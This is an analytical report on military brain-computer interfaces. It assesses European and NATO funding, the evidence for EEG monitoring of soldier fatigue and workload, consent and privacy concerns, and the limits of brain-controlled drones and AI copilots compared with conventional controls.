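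The wording commits Thales only to a helmet with room for a brain sensor. In Thales' *Developing brain-machine interface applications can only be done*, the company says it also wants to measure brain activity within EPIIC, but adds that much remains to be proven about using BCIs on operators. FLYING's *EU-Funded EPIIC Makes Call for Fighter Pilot, Cockpit Innovations* reports that the consortium invited outside start-ups and researchers to propose algorithms for monitoring a crew's situational awareness and emotional state in real time.

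*Enhanced Pilot Interfaces & Interactions for fighter Cockpit*, from the European aeronautics research network EASN, describes a 2025 event near Bordeaux where the partners showed more than 35 technology mock-ups, including approaches to crew monitoring. Officials from the French, German, Spanish and Swedish defence ministries attended. A mock-up can show how a display would respond to a tired pilot without measuring anyone's fatigue, and the account does not identify which sensors the monitoring system used.

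Other EDF projects are further from neurotechnology. The table separates projects that mention the brain or mental state from those that only monitor or equip soldiers.

| EDF project or plan | What it covers | Link to brain sensing |
|---|---|---|
| EPIIC, 2021 call | Interfaces for future fighter cockpits | Brain activity is one of three possible helmet measurements |
| WEMOR, 2022 call | Feasibility of a single wearable device to monitor soldiers' health | Measures "biomarkers"; the fund's plan does not mention the brain |
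| ARMETISS, 2022 call | Smart textiles for soldiers' equipment | None named |
| Plans for 2025–2027 | Monitoring the physical and cognitive state of patients and soldiers on foot | Possible, but no sensor specified |
| 2026 calls | Weapons, vehicles, sensors, AI and other technologies | No topic title names brain sensing or BCIs |

The European Commission's *European Defence Fund Indicative multiannual perspective 2025-2027* (2025) lists "human performance enhancement" among the results the European Defence Fund should help achieve by 2027, but it does not require the Commission to spend anything. In the Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025), the only topic in the category for medicine and human factors is worth €15 million and concerns decontamination after chemical, biological or nuclear attacks.

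A BCI project could still win money in 2026, because the fund has open calls for small companies, research organisations and disruptive technologies, although it has no call specifically for neurotechnology. ASDNews' *Smart Textiles, C2 and Radar* (2024) shows why a keyword search can mislead. The full title of ARMETISS includes "integrated Soldier System", which can sound like a link between soldier and machine, but the project is about fabric. Exoskeletons, which support the body, are BCIs only if brain signals control them.

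### NATO reviews the science but pays for little of it

NATO's Science and Technology Organization provides a forum for research that member countries mostly fund themselves. One product of this arrangement, *Neuroenhancement in Military Personnel* (2024), reviews ways to improve soldiers' thinking with neurotechnology. The researchers came from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. Jan van Erp of the Dutch research organisation TNO chaired the group, but nine of its 13 members and contributors worked for American institutions, so the review is weak evidence of a European programme.

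The group covered six kinds of neuromodulation, including magnetic pulses, electrical currents and focused ultrasound. It also covered neurofeedback, in which people watch their own brain activity, measured with EEG, fMRI or fNIRS, and try to change it. It called several of these approaches promising but also devoted a chapter to weaknesses in the research, including side effects, poor reproducibility, conflicts of interest and the gap between laboratory and field.

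Improving one mental ability may also make another worse. A stimulator that helped a sentry concentrate on one screen would be a poor purchase if the sentry then noticed less elsewhere. The group recommended research on such losses, on repeated use and on differences between individuals. An army would need all of these answers before issuing a stimulator, so the review reads more like a research agenda than a case for buying equipment.

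A second group worked on measuring mental workload. Heaton, Kallinen and colleagues expect soldiers' ability to manage mental workload to limit what they can do on a future battlefield, and argue that any remedy needs validated ways to measure the burden new equipment imposes. NATO also adopted a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement in 2024, though Hensing and Schlecht found it more substantial on other kinds of biotechnology. A separate NATO command works on cognitive warfare.

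NATO funds companies through its Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA). The accelerator's initial grants are €100,000, about one three-hundredth of the NAFAS budget. Its 2025 themes included human health and performance, which could cover brain sensors but also unrelated products such as wound dressings. Grants of this size can help a start-up meet military customers, but they cannot pay for the development of a new BCI.

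### Britain and France

The British Ministry of Defence has published ideas about neurotechnology but has not announced a large programme to build it. It produced its best-known paper, *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* (2021), jointly with the German armed forces' planning office. The paper encourages planners to think of a person as a platform, like a ship or an aircraft. Hensing and Schlecht report that it rated both implanted and non-invasive brain interfaces as having "high transformative potential" but also found significant policy problems. It advised the two countries to understand the technology and be ready to use it, but did not advise them to buy it.

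Britain's larger public investment in neurotechnology is civilian. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government modelled partly on DARPA, has a £69 million programme on precise ways to treat brain disorders. British neurotechnology start-ups also raised almost $150 million in 2024, according to Hensing and Schlecht. Defence may later benefit from either the ARIA programme or the start-ups' work.

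In 2020 France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, issued an opinion on the "augmented soldier". The committee supported continued research, partly so that France would not fall behind other countries. But it ruled out changes that would undermine a soldier's free will or control over the use of force, or make it harder to return to civilian life. Florence Parly, the minister at the time, said France had no current plans for invasive enhancement.

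Those limits allow sensors that a pilot can take off after a flight. Thales and the aircraft maker Dassault both take part in EPIIC, giving French industry a central role in the EU's main project of this kind. However, the committee's approval of research is not evidence of a French military BCI, and the EU funds EPIIC.

### Should Europe spend more?

Hensing and Schlecht call Europe's approach to military neurotechnology "timid and reactive". They want Germany and the EU to go beyond monitoring the field, invest in applied military research and infrastructure shared by civilian and military projects, and work more closely with NATO. They cite Russia's war against Ukraine and the American and Chinese militaries' involvement in neurotechnology, and argue that Europe will have more influence over the rules if it also develops the technology.

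The evidence that military neurotechnology gives an advantage is weak. The American and Chinese programmes show that armed forces are interested, but N3 ended without a public demonstration of its full target, and the PLA has not announced a BCI in regular service. Europe may so far have lost very little by spending less. There is a better case for a modest programme than for racing the United States and China, because governments need people who can test a supplier's claims and recognise a rival's real breakthrough. Hensing and Schlecht's chapter on defence leaves out EPIIC, which suggests that Europe's effort is slightly larger than they imply, though by far less than €75 million.

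*From vision to reality* (2024), a research paper for the Council of the EU that does not represent its official position, is more cautious about the near term. It suggests that BCIs could eventually "revolutionise warfare", but draws its examples largely from American research. It contrasts DARPA's military investment with the EU's emphasis on medicine and ethics. It also cites estimates that 15–30% of people may not produce brain signals strong enough to operate a BCI reliably. An army could select recruits who can use one for a specialist role, but it could not easily make the device standard equipment.

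The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, approaches neurotechnology through health rather than defence. Its *Wired for the future* points out that much of modern neurotechnology began in Europe, including the deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease that Alim-Louis Benabid's team developed in Grenoble. A later paper, *Towards an EU neurotechnology strategy*, argues that only broad research funds and a patchwork of rules now cover the field.

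Both think tanks want a clearer European strategy, but they might fund different things. A better treatment for Parkinson's disease would meet the Centre's aims even if it had no military use. Defence funding would do little about the shortage of private capital. According to the Council paper, Onward, a leading European company, had raised about €170 million in ten years, compared with $687 million for Neuralink.

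### The wall between civilian and defence research

EU law reserves Horizon Europe, the main research programme, for civilian applications and leaves military research to the European Defence Fund (EDF). The division is awkward for neurotechnology because the same electrodes and decoders can serve a patient, an office worker or a pilot. Hensing and Schlecht note that no single feature makes a device military.

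A university that uses Horizon money to build a decoder that detects fatigue in lorry drivers cannot include a trial with fighter pilots in the same project. It would have to find defence partners and apply to the EDF, which has "spin-in" calls for bringing civilian results into military research. That takes time, and some laboratories could not take part at all, because many German universities have "civilian clauses" that commit them to non-military research. The Cyberagentur avoided this problem in NAFAS by paying for basic development and security applications under one contract.

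Hensing and Schlecht consider blanket refusals of military research poorly suited to a field in which armed forces are already deeply involved, although they defend each researcher's right to decline. But keeping civilian and military research separate has advantages. Patients who allow scientists to record their brains for medical research may not want the data used to train a military system. Defence partners may also restrict publication, and decoders have improved partly because researchers share recordings and code. In 2018, the Human Brain Project's ethics advisers asked the Commission to reconcile its open science policy with the need to restrict some dual-use research.

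The Commission has since moved towards a looser separation between civilian and military research. A 2024 white paper set out three options: keep the existing system, lift the civilian-only rule in parts of the next research programme, or create a separate fund for dual-use work. The Commission's July 2025 proposal for the 2028–2034 budget would open Horizon Europe to dual-use research, subject to agreement by member states and the European Parliament. A laboratory could then plan for both patients and military pilots from the start. But the change would not override universities' civilian clauses or oblige any European armed force to buy the resulting technology.

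## Can brain sensors tell commanders when a soldier is overloaded or tired?

Germany's NAFAS project and the EU's fighter cockpit project both assume that software can recognise when an operator is struggling. EEG readings change when drivers, divers and pilots work harder or sleep less, and the change often appears in group averages. But published tests are much less convincing on whether EEG can show that one person is overloaded or tired at a given moment, which is what a commander would need to know.

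### How a headset estimates workload

To calibrate a passive BCI, the user does easy and hard tasks while wearing the headset. In the n-back task, letters appear one at a time and the user presses a button when a letter matches the one shown n steps earlier. The task takes far more effort when n is three than when n is one. Fatigue researchers often use the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT), in which people respond as fast as they can to a signal that appears at random intervals. They test the same person when rested and again after long hours of work or too little sleep.

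Software then divides the EEG into windows of a few seconds and measures the power, or strength, of the signal in several frequency bands. Theta waves, at 4 to 8 hertz, tend to strengthen over the front of the head when people have more to keep in mind. Alpha waves, at 8 to 12 hertz, tend to weaken towards the back of the head when people concentrate on what they see, and strengthen when their attention drifts.

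A classifier combines these measurements into a probability. With only two of them, a common formula is

P(overload) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁ × theta + b₂ × alpha

The calibration session sets the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂. If the probability of overload passes a threshold, such as 0.8, the system sends an alert to the user, the machine or a commander. Lowering the threshold catches more real overload but produces more false alerts.

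The score is hard to interpret because theta rises with fatigue as well as workload. Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues (2026), in *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, warn that many supposed signs of fatigue also appear with stress, drowsiness or a heavy workload. The distinction matters because an overloaded operator needs less to do, while one who has lost focus during hours of monotonous monitoring may need a break or a more active job.

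### Tests with drivers, divers and pilots

*EEG Theta Power Activity Reflects Workload among Army Combat Drivers* (Diaz-Piedra, Sebastián and Di Stasi, 2020) reports an early test of 39 Spanish army drivers in a moving simulator of a light military vehicle. Each drove three routes of about five minutes each: a flat patrol through a town in Mali, a mountain road in Afghanistan with mines and rocks, and a test track with a very steep ramp. Six electrodes recorded the drivers' EEG, and the data were usable for 35 of them.

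Average theta power was 2.49 units in the town, 2.74 on the mountain road and 2.83 on the track. It was reliably lower in the town than on the two harder routes, which did not differ reliably from each other. The drivers rated those two differently, though. On a 100-point workload questionnaire, they gave the mountain road 46, the track 36 and the town 13. The differences in theta were also small compared with the variation between drivers. At one frontal electrode, the average rose from 1.97 in the town to 2.20 on the mountain road, while the standard deviation was about 0.85. It would therefore be hard to judge a driver's workload from a single reading without knowing that driver's normal level.

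Morrone, Coakley and colleagues (2025), in *Neural indicators of sleep loss and sleep propensity in male military trainees*, followed seven British trainee military divers through a normal week and a week of simulated operations, when their sleep fell from 7.4 to 5.4 hours a night. Theta and alpha EEG power rose while the men took the psychomotor vigilance test, which measures reaction time, but they also reacted more slowly and missed more signals. Their EEG showed no reliable difference between the weeks when they rested with their eyes closed or followed a moving target. The EEG therefore showed the effect of sleep loss only during a test whose scores already showed it.

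The EEG result is also less certain than it looks. The statistical test treated 30 pairs of recordings from seven men as independent, although recordings from the same person tend to resemble each other. The hard week combined lost sleep with extra work, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

Some researchers have moved from simulators to real aircraft. Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring pilots’ mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression*, reanalysed EEG that another team had recorded in a light aircraft. Each pilot went around the airfield twice, first watching an instructor fly and then flying. The classifier used two-second windows of data from six dry electrodes, which need no gel. It correctly identified whether a pilot was watching or flying 84.6% of the time on average for 17 pilots, compared with about 50% for guessing.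 Accuracy was 97% for one pilot and 60% for another.

That average probably overstates how well the classifier detects workload. The pilots always watched first and flew second, so the classifier could have learned to recognise arm movements or gradual changes in the electrodes. The researchers also trained and tested it on windows from the same flight, so the result does not show that it would work the next day. Haseeb and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same two conditions in which theta was stronger while the pilots were only watching, the opposite of the pattern in the Spanish drivers.

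A system that needed no personal calibration would be far easier to issue to troops. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft*, a 2026 study, cites a simulator experiment in which a classifier reached 82.6% accuracy on pilots it had not trained on. It also notes that most such research has taken place in simulators, which have no engine vibration and less electrical interference. Hamann and colleagues expect pilots to need personal calibration, perhaps repeated often, and knew of no monitoring system in operational use in cockpits.

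### How false alerts add up

Suppose a classifier scores a soldier every 10 seconds and wrongly reports overload 5% of the time. An eight-hour shift contains 2,880 scores, so a soldier who was never overloaded would set off 2,880 × 0.05 = 144 false alerts. A commander responsible for 30 such soldiers would receive 4,320.

If the soldier is overloaded for ten minutes of the shift, or 60 scores, and the classifier catches 80% of them, it produces 48 correct alerts. The other 2,820 scores produce 141 false alerts, so only about a quarter of the alerts are correct.

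Requiring three positive scores in a row would reduce false alerts. If errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.000125, and the expected number of false alerts would fall to about 0.4 per shift. The actual number would probably be higher because errors are not independent. A loose electrode or a clenched jaw can affect one window after another.

Suppose one false positive raises the chance of another in the next window from 5% to 50%, while the overall rate stays at 5%. The 144 errors would then form about 72 separate runs, and a quarter of those would last for at least three scores. The rule would produce about 18 false alerts per shift, about 50 times as many as the simple calculation predicts. It would also miss more real overload. If the classifier had an 80% chance of detecting overload at each score, and its misses were independent, the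 rule would catch only 51% of episodes that lasted exactly three scores.

Even the 5% rate is optimistic. The classifier in the flight study was wrong about 15% of the time, which would mean more than 400 false alerts per shift if it erred equally often in both conditions. Fatigue should be easier to monitor than overload because it builds up slowly, so software can average readings over many minutes. A sudden overload may end before the average changes.

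### Does EEG add anything to cheaper measures?

| Measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction-time test | Measures performance directly | Interrupts work, for ten minutes in the divers' version |
| Questionnaire | Cheap and quick | Interrupts work or comes too late; people can hide fatigue |
| Camera on the eyes | Needs no contact with the head | Glare, glasses and head movement affect it |
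| Heart-rate sensor | Many watches already contain one | Exercise and heat also change heart rate |
| EEG | Tracks brain activity from moment to moment | Movement and electrical noise corrupt the signal |

The case for some kind of sensor is fairly strong. According to *To assure aviation safety*, a 2026 study of pilot fatigue, pilots judge their own tiredness poorly and some conceal it. Reaction-time tests are harder to fake, but a pilot cannot take one while landing an aircraft.

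That sensor does not have to record the brain. *Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection* describes a system that combines heart-rate variability with eye tracking and uses no EEG. Hamann and colleagues cite a webcam system that detected signs of fatigue such as yawning with over 96% accuracy, though recognising a yawn is easier than judging whether someone can still do the job. In *Real-time monitoring of military health and readiness* (2025), de Vries, van der Wal and colleagues cite a model that used heart rate and movement to predict heat stroke 33 to 69 minutes before collapse. Researchers could check those predictions because heat stroke is a clear medical event, whereas "overload" has no equally clear definition.

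*Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation*, a 2026 paper, cites experiments in industry and control rooms in which EEG and eye tracking together classified workload better than either did alone. Drone operators, like control-room staff, sit at screens, so the combination may suit them better than it would suit infantry on the move.

EEG may be most distinctive in its ability to show what a pilot is paying attention to. An eye tracker shows where the pilot is looking, but people can look at a dial without taking in the reading. Hamann and colleagues describe a method in which each instrument flickers at its own rate, too faintly to be distracting. The pilot's brain responds more strongly at the rate of the instrument that has their attention, even if they are looking elsewhere. In one 45-minute monitoring test, the response to a faint flicker weakened before people's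 attention lapsed. A warning at that point could prevent a mistake, whereas a slow reaction reveals the lapse only after it has happened.

A fair test would compare cheap sensors alone with the same sensors plus EEG, using the same people and tasks, on a day not included in the software's training data. The driver and diver studies were not designed to do this, but in both, a simpler measure did at least as well as EEG.

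### The Air Force's headphone project

The US Air Force's $1.2 million contract with Neurable runs from June 2025 to February 2027. The contract summary, *PRISM (Persistent Readiness Insight & Sensing for Mission optimization)* (2025), describes the company's planned software for detecting attention, stress, mental load, fatigue and signs of mild traumatic brain injury. The intended users, including Air Force Special Operations Command personnel, would wear hearing protection with EEG sensors on duty and Neurable's consumer headphones off duty, both of which would stream data continuously. Neurable also wants to add heart-rate, movement and eye or facial data, which suggests that it does not expect EEG alone to be enough.

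According to Sternstein, researchers will compare volunteers' brain activity with their performance under different conditions, such as a memory test with and without sleep deprivation. The software will then look for patterns that go with good and bad performance. Later, it would alert service members when their signals changed, in the hope that they would learn to adjust their behaviour and brain activity. Neurable's consumer headphones already similarly tell users when they have "earned a Brain Break".

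Neither Neurable nor the Air Force appears to have published accuracy figures from this project. *Real Science, No Mess* (Piper, 2026), a post on Neurable's website, reports that in an earlier collaboration the Air Force Research Laboratory compared the company's headphones with a gel-based headset and found similar signal strength. In a second experiment, people named the colours of words while researchers interrupted them with maths problems. Their "focus score" fell after each interruption and took 20 to 30 seconds to recover. People with higher scores also reacted faster. The post doesn't give the number of participants, and a desk task is weak evidence of how the headphones would perform in a noisy aircraft. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts*, a 2026 review, cites a comparison in which consumer headsets produced usable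 signals outside the laboratory but were less stable than research equipment.

Neurable has also tested its hearing protection on people training to blast through doors and walls. Howell-Munson, Piper and colleagues report in *Real-Time Brain Health Monitoring During Blast Overpressure Using EEG Integrated Hearing Protection* that slow brain waves, including theta, strengthened among 12 participants over the training week. During live exercises, the changes peaked 10 to 15 minutes after a blast. In a summary with the same title, Piper, Lapborisuth and colleagues (2026) write that the changes correlated with reported symptoms and call them "objective biomarkers" of mild traumatic brain injury.

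That conclusion goes too far, because tiring days and short nights can also strengthen theta, as the British divers showed. The weekly rise may therefore have little to do with blasts. The timing of the changes during exercises is better evidence of a blast effect, but the participants were moving around, and the company used its own software to remove the resulting noise. Health.mil's *Blast Overpressure Provider Support Tool* (2025), a US military guide for clinicians, says that low-level blasts from troops' own weapons and charges do not typically cause mild traumatic brain injury. These blasts can cause fatigue and slowed thinking, so a link between EEG and symptoms does not establish an injury. All five researchers work for Neurable, so it is especially important that an independent group repeat the study.

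### Adding stimulation during sleep

DARPA wants to go beyond detecting tiredness to improving sleep and cognitive performance. In *Wearable System for Engineering Sleep and Cognitive Performance* (2026), it asked small companies for a device that monitors a sleeping person's nervous system and responds with precisely timed sound or light. For example, the device might detect the slow waves of deep sleep and play a quiet click to strengthen the next wave. Companies would have to show at least a 15% improvement in cognitive measures under operational stress. A first award is worth $314,000 over nine months, and a second up to $2.5 million.

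EEG is more promising for sleep than for combat because a sleeping user lies still. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, a 2026 review, also finds the evidence for wearable EEG more consistent in sleep research than in tracking attention or fatigue. But a mistake is more serious when the sensor is linked to a stimulator that plays sounds, because a badly timed sound could wake the soldier, while a false alert wastes a commander's time.

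### Can a soldier refuse?

The argument for monitoring is that it could prevent accidents and get injured people to a doctor sooner. A pilot who hides exhaustion endangers others too. According to NextGen Defense, a defence news site, most clinical assessments for blast injury happen hours or days after exposure. William Aue of the Air Force Research Laboratory told Sternstein that many service members would probably welcome a fatigue monitor if they thought it made them more effective.

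Critics doubt that people under orders can give free consent. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the US National Defense University, told Sternstein in a personal capacity that troops need "ongoing, active informed consent" and a chance to opt out without penalty. A formal right to refuse may offer little protection if the people who agree to wear the headset get the best assignments.

The other concern is that brain monitoring could harm careers. Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist at the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, fears that superiors could discriminate against people whose brains do not respond to the training. EEG can also reveal conditions such as epilepsy, so a fatigue headset might produce evidence that ends a pilot's career. Adam Molnar, Neurable's co-founder, replied that the feedback is "informational and user-centered" and that the company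 is not "enforcing neurological conformity". Yet the plans in the contract summary include immediate feedback for "both the soldier and commander" and standardising cognitive readiness across Air Force units. These plans make it reasonable to worry that the data could affect promotion and discipline, although neither the company nor the Air Force has proposed using it that way.

A working product could not keep the anonymity that protects volunteers in the study, because a commander's alert is useful only if it identifies the soldier. Aue says the laboratory anonymises the recordings during experiments, and Neurable says its sensors filter out data that the software does not need and encrypt the rest in transit. These steps reduce the risk from hackers, although Jared Genser, the foundation's co-founder, warns that better AI could eventually link anonymous recordings back to individuals.

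Armed forces do have rules for research. Before the divers volunteered, Morrone and colleagues briefed them without anyone from the divers' chain of command present and told them they could withdraw at any time. The US Defense Department bars superiors from influencing a subordinate's decision to join a study. Aue says participants in the Air Force research are "fully informed" beforehand.

Routine use is different, because troops cannot normally decline equipment they are ordered to wear. US health privacy rules also let medical providers share a service member's information with commanders to determine fitness for duty. Aue acknowledged that conversations about ethical use and military doctrine still "need to occur", which suggests that the Air Force had not settled its policy for brain data by January 2026.

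One compromise would be to send personal alerts only to the soldier and give commanders a summary for the whole unit. De Vries and colleagues consider unit-level data useful for commanders' decisions. But in a team of six, a commander could often guess whose score had dropped. And if only the exhausted pilot receives the warning, the pilot can ignore it, which weakens the safety argument for monitoring.

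## Can people control drones and weapons better through a brain interface?

Armed forces want to use brain signals to control machines as well as to monitor their operators. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe the control of uncrewed vehicles as a key reason for developing military neurotechnology. People have steered real and simulated aircraft with brain signals, but no public experiment has shown a healthy person doing so better than with a hand controller. The strongest results come from people with paralysis who cannot use a hand controller, and from systems in which AI handles much of the control.

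### How much a brain signal can convey

Researchers often measure a BCI's speed in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. If a user picks one of N commands and the device gets it right with probability P, each selection conveys

B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is the information a perfect device would convey, and the other two subtract what is lost to errors. With four commands and 80% accuracy, B = 2 − 0.26 − 0.78, or about 0.96 bits per selection. At one selection every two seconds, that is about 29 bits a minute, or 0.5 bits a second. The formula assumes that all commands are equally likely and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones, which is rarely exactly true.

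A bit rate can also hide frequent errors, which matter a great deal for weapons. At 80% accuracy, the chance of getting ten commands in a row right is only about 11%. The device could require the same selection twice before acting. If errors were independent, this would cut the share of accepted commands that are wrong from 20% to about 2%, but it would raise the average time per accepted command from two seconds to about six.

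Implants are much faster. Willsey, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, measured 2.6 bits a second when a paralysed man moved virtual fingers to targets. The man with ALS in Card and colleagues' study reached 2.9 bits a second with a cursor and 56 words a minute by attempted speech. Neuralink said in 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 bits a second on the company's own cursor test, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse.

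| Method | Selecting or pointing, bits per second | Text, words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Four-command EEG example above | 0.5 | – |
| Implant, Willsey and colleagues | 2.6 | – |
| Implant, Card and colleagues | 2.9 | 56 |
| Neuralink's first patient, by the company's account | 8 | – |
| Joystick | About 2 | – |
| Mouse | 4 to 5 in standard tests, about 10 in Neuralink's | – |
| Muscle-sensing wristband | – | About 21 |
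| Keyboard, ordinary typist | – | About 40 |
| Conversation | – | About 150 |

The bit rates come from different tasks and formulas, as the two figures for a mouse show, so small gaps mean little. A joystick also works better for steering than for the pointing tests that produced its score. But the table suggests that implants are approaching the speed of hand-held devices, while a simple EEG interface is several times slower. A healthy soldier can talk almost three times as fast as the speech implant and needs only a microphone.

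The wristband is a more serious alternative to EEG. It picks up the electrical activity of forearm muscles, which is much stronger than the brain signals EEG measures at the scalp. It doesn't require surgery, but the user needs a working arm. Meta sells one for controlling its smart glasses, and in a study the company published in 2025, people used the technology to write about 21 words a minute with small handwriting movements.

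### What people have flown and steered

In 2015 DARPA revealed that Jan Scheuermann, a paralysed woman with two electrode arrays in her motor cortex, had flown a simulated F-35 fighter. Her research team at the University of Pittsburgh later described six sessions and judged them by whether she could follow requested manoeuvres without diving, spinning or crashing. The sessions showed that a person can keep a simulated aircraft under control with brain signals, but not how well she would compare with a pilot using a stick. In 2018 a DARPA official said another volunteer had controlled three simulated aircraft at once, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the flying was automatic.

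Willsey and colleagues describe such control in much more detail. Their 69-year-old volunteer had a spinal cord injury and 192 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. After calibration, a neural network converted his brain signals into finger speeds. He could then move three groups of virtual fingers independently, with the thumb moving in two dimensions. The fingers' positions steered a virtual quadcopter around courses marked with rings.

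When the researchers increased the dimensions of control from two to four, the volunteer's average time to reach a target rose from 1.33 to 1.98 seconds, though practice brought it down to 1.58. The experiment was valuable to the volunteer, who had named flying a quadcopter as his top priority. But a drone operator with working hands would gain nothing from a system that decodes finger movements, because they can already move their fingers.

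Flying with EEG is cruder. Edelman and colleagues describe the first continuous flight of a physical quadcopter using EEG. The pilot controlled one dimension by imagining moving the left or right hand, and the other by imagining moving both hands or by resting. This is harder than the usual cursor test because a flying aircraft needs constant commands, while a cursor can stay idle until the next trial.

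The Australian Army's demonstration with a robot dog, announced in 2023, is closer to a military use. Soldiers wore an augmented-reality headset with sensors at the back of the head, over the visual part of the brain. The headset displayed squares that flickered at different rates, and the sensors detected which one a soldier was concentrating on. The flickering cockpit instruments that Hamann and colleagues describe work on the same principle. The University of Technology Sydney, which developed the sensors, said the system had nine commands, took two seconds per selection, and was up to 94% accurate. At 94% accuracy, each selection conveys about 2.7 bits, or 1.3 bits a second, which is very good for EEG.

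But an eye tracker could probably detect the same choice, as with Jacques Vidal's on-screen maze in the 1970s. Card and colleagues' volunteer, who had both an implant and an eye tracker, usually pressed the buttons in the BCI's own software with his gaze and used the neural cursor for his computer.

| Demonstration | What the user commanded | What the software did alone |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated aircraft, Pittsburgh implant | The aircraft's movement | Turned the output of a decoder built for a robotic arm into flight controls |
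| Virtual quadcopter, Willsey and colleagues | Continuous positions of three finger groups | Turned finger positions into flight |
| Physical quadcopter, EEG | Left or right, up or down | Kept the aircraft stable and moving forward |
| Robot dog, EEG | A choice among nine squares | Walked, balanced and carried out the chosen command |

### How an AI copilot fills in the movement

The robot dog needed few commands because it could walk by itself. In shared control, an AI also estimates what the user is trying to do and helps to complete it. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested this at UCLA with three healthy people and a man paralysed from the waist down (*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, 2024).

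Each volunteer used four actions to move a cursor left, right, up or down. The healthy volunteers moved their hands or feet, while the paralysed man tried to move his legs or kept still. A neural network extracted features from the EEG, and a second, continually updated model turned them into a cursor speed and direction. The researchers worried that the network might learn to decode eye movements, since people look where they want the cursor to go. So they trained it on a task in which the words "left leg", for example, might appear at the upper right of the screen, so that where the volunteers looked did not reveal the intended action.

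The copilot used the cursor's position and decoded movements, not the EEG itself, to estimate the probability that the user was heading for each possible target, and pulled the cursor towards the likely ones. The researchers could train it on simulated users because it needed only cursor movements. In the test, it raised the number of targets hit per minute by 2.3 times for the healthy volunteers and 4.3 times for the paralysed man. The later journal version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), reports slightly smaller gains of 2.1 and 3.9 times.

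Most of the improvement came at the end of the movement. The median time to settle on a target after first touching it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds, but the time to reach the target did not fall reliably. The person's brain signals got the cursor to roughly the right place, and the AI made the fine adjustments that are hard to make with EEG.

A second copilot helped users control a robotic arm. It used a camera to find coloured blocks and the crosses marking where they belonged, and it picked up a block once the user had steered the arm to within about 2.5 centimetres of it. Without this help, the user had to hold the arm over the block to trigger a grasp. In a task with one block per trial, the healthy volunteers' successes rose from 25 out of 80 to 63 out of 80, and the paralysed man's rose from none out of 32 to 10.

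In a longer task, the paralysed man moved four blocks to assigned places, and 93% of the blocks ended up in the right place. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) says he took about six and a half minutes and could not do it without AI. The direct comparison with and without AI appears to come from the one-block task, where he still failed more than two-thirds of the time with the copilot on. He did better in the longer task partly because he could correct mistakes, for example by moving a misplaced block again.

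The volunteers were also not a random sample. Two other people with paraplegia came for a day of testing, but the researchers could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough and did not continue with them. Other mental actions might have worked for them. An army that wanted to issue such a system widely would have to look for a mental action that worked for each soldier whose signals were weak.

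### Why better autonomy can make the brain link unnecessary

A copilot makes a slow BCI useful by reducing the number of decisions the person has to convey. Steering an arm to a block takes a long series of small corrections, but choosing one of eight blocks takes only three bits, which the four-command EEG device above could convey in about six seconds.

The same approach can work for a group of robots. *A Low-complexity Brain-computer Interface for High-complexity Robot Swarm Control* (2022) describes an ordered catalogue of swarm behaviours that a user searches with simple, error-prone brain signals, like looking up a word in a dictionary by checking whether it comes earlier or later. Picking one of 1,000 behaviours takes about ten bits of information. If each answer is 80% accurate, it conveys 0.28 bits, so the search needs about 36 answers, or a little over a minute at two seconds each.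 This is an ingenious way to send a complicated order through a very poor channel, but someone with a touchscreen could find the same item in a menu within seconds.

When a machine can do most of a task itself, the user can control it with almost any signal. In *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control*, a 2018 experiment, seven healthy men wore a motorised frame on one arm that could detect a cup, reach for it and bring it to the mouth, so the wearer only had to trigger each step. The men started 75% of the steps within 4.1 seconds using EEG, and within 1.9 seconds using sensors that detect eye movements. The frame's autonomy made both EEG and the simpler eye-movement sensors good enough for the task.

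Air forces plan to use drones in much the same way. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) describes American plans for up to five armed drones to accompany each fighter jet. The pilot would give the drones orders, such as where to fly and what to look for, and could take over if necessary, but would not continuously steer them or operate their sensors. A pilot could give most of those orders by voice or with a few buttons.

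That leaves a narrower case for the BCI, when the user's other means of control are busy. Tech.eu's *Cerebionics wants to turn human intent into commands for machines* (2026) describes a start-up that wants to offer a portable BCI for people whose hands, eyes or voice are already occupied. A soldier carrying a casualty who has to stay silent might want a way to send one extra command. This is a reasonable niche, but movement corrupts EEG, and a finger-worn button or a wristband would be an obvious alternative. The company would need to show that its BCI outperforms these devices in a test on moving people.

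### Would a faster link leave more time for judgement?

Some analysts share the hope of Al Emondi, N3's manager, that BCIs could keep people involved in increasingly fast conflicts. In 2020 Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels of RAND, an American research institute, built a national security game in which specialists in military operations, human performance and neurology considered how using BCIs in combat might change tactics. According to RAND's summary, which DefenceTalk republished, they concluded that BCIs would probably be useful in future operations but would create new vulnerabilities, and that many service members would be slow to trust them. They also wrote, in a passage that Enemark quotes, that BCIs might become "the only way to have humans remain effectively engaged" in wartime decisions.

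A game like this can show how officers would use a BCI that works as the organisers describe, but not whether such a BCI is possible or would work better than a good screen and a well-placed switch. The game also took place in 2020, before most of the shared-control results, so it is weak evidence about how people and current AI would divide the work.

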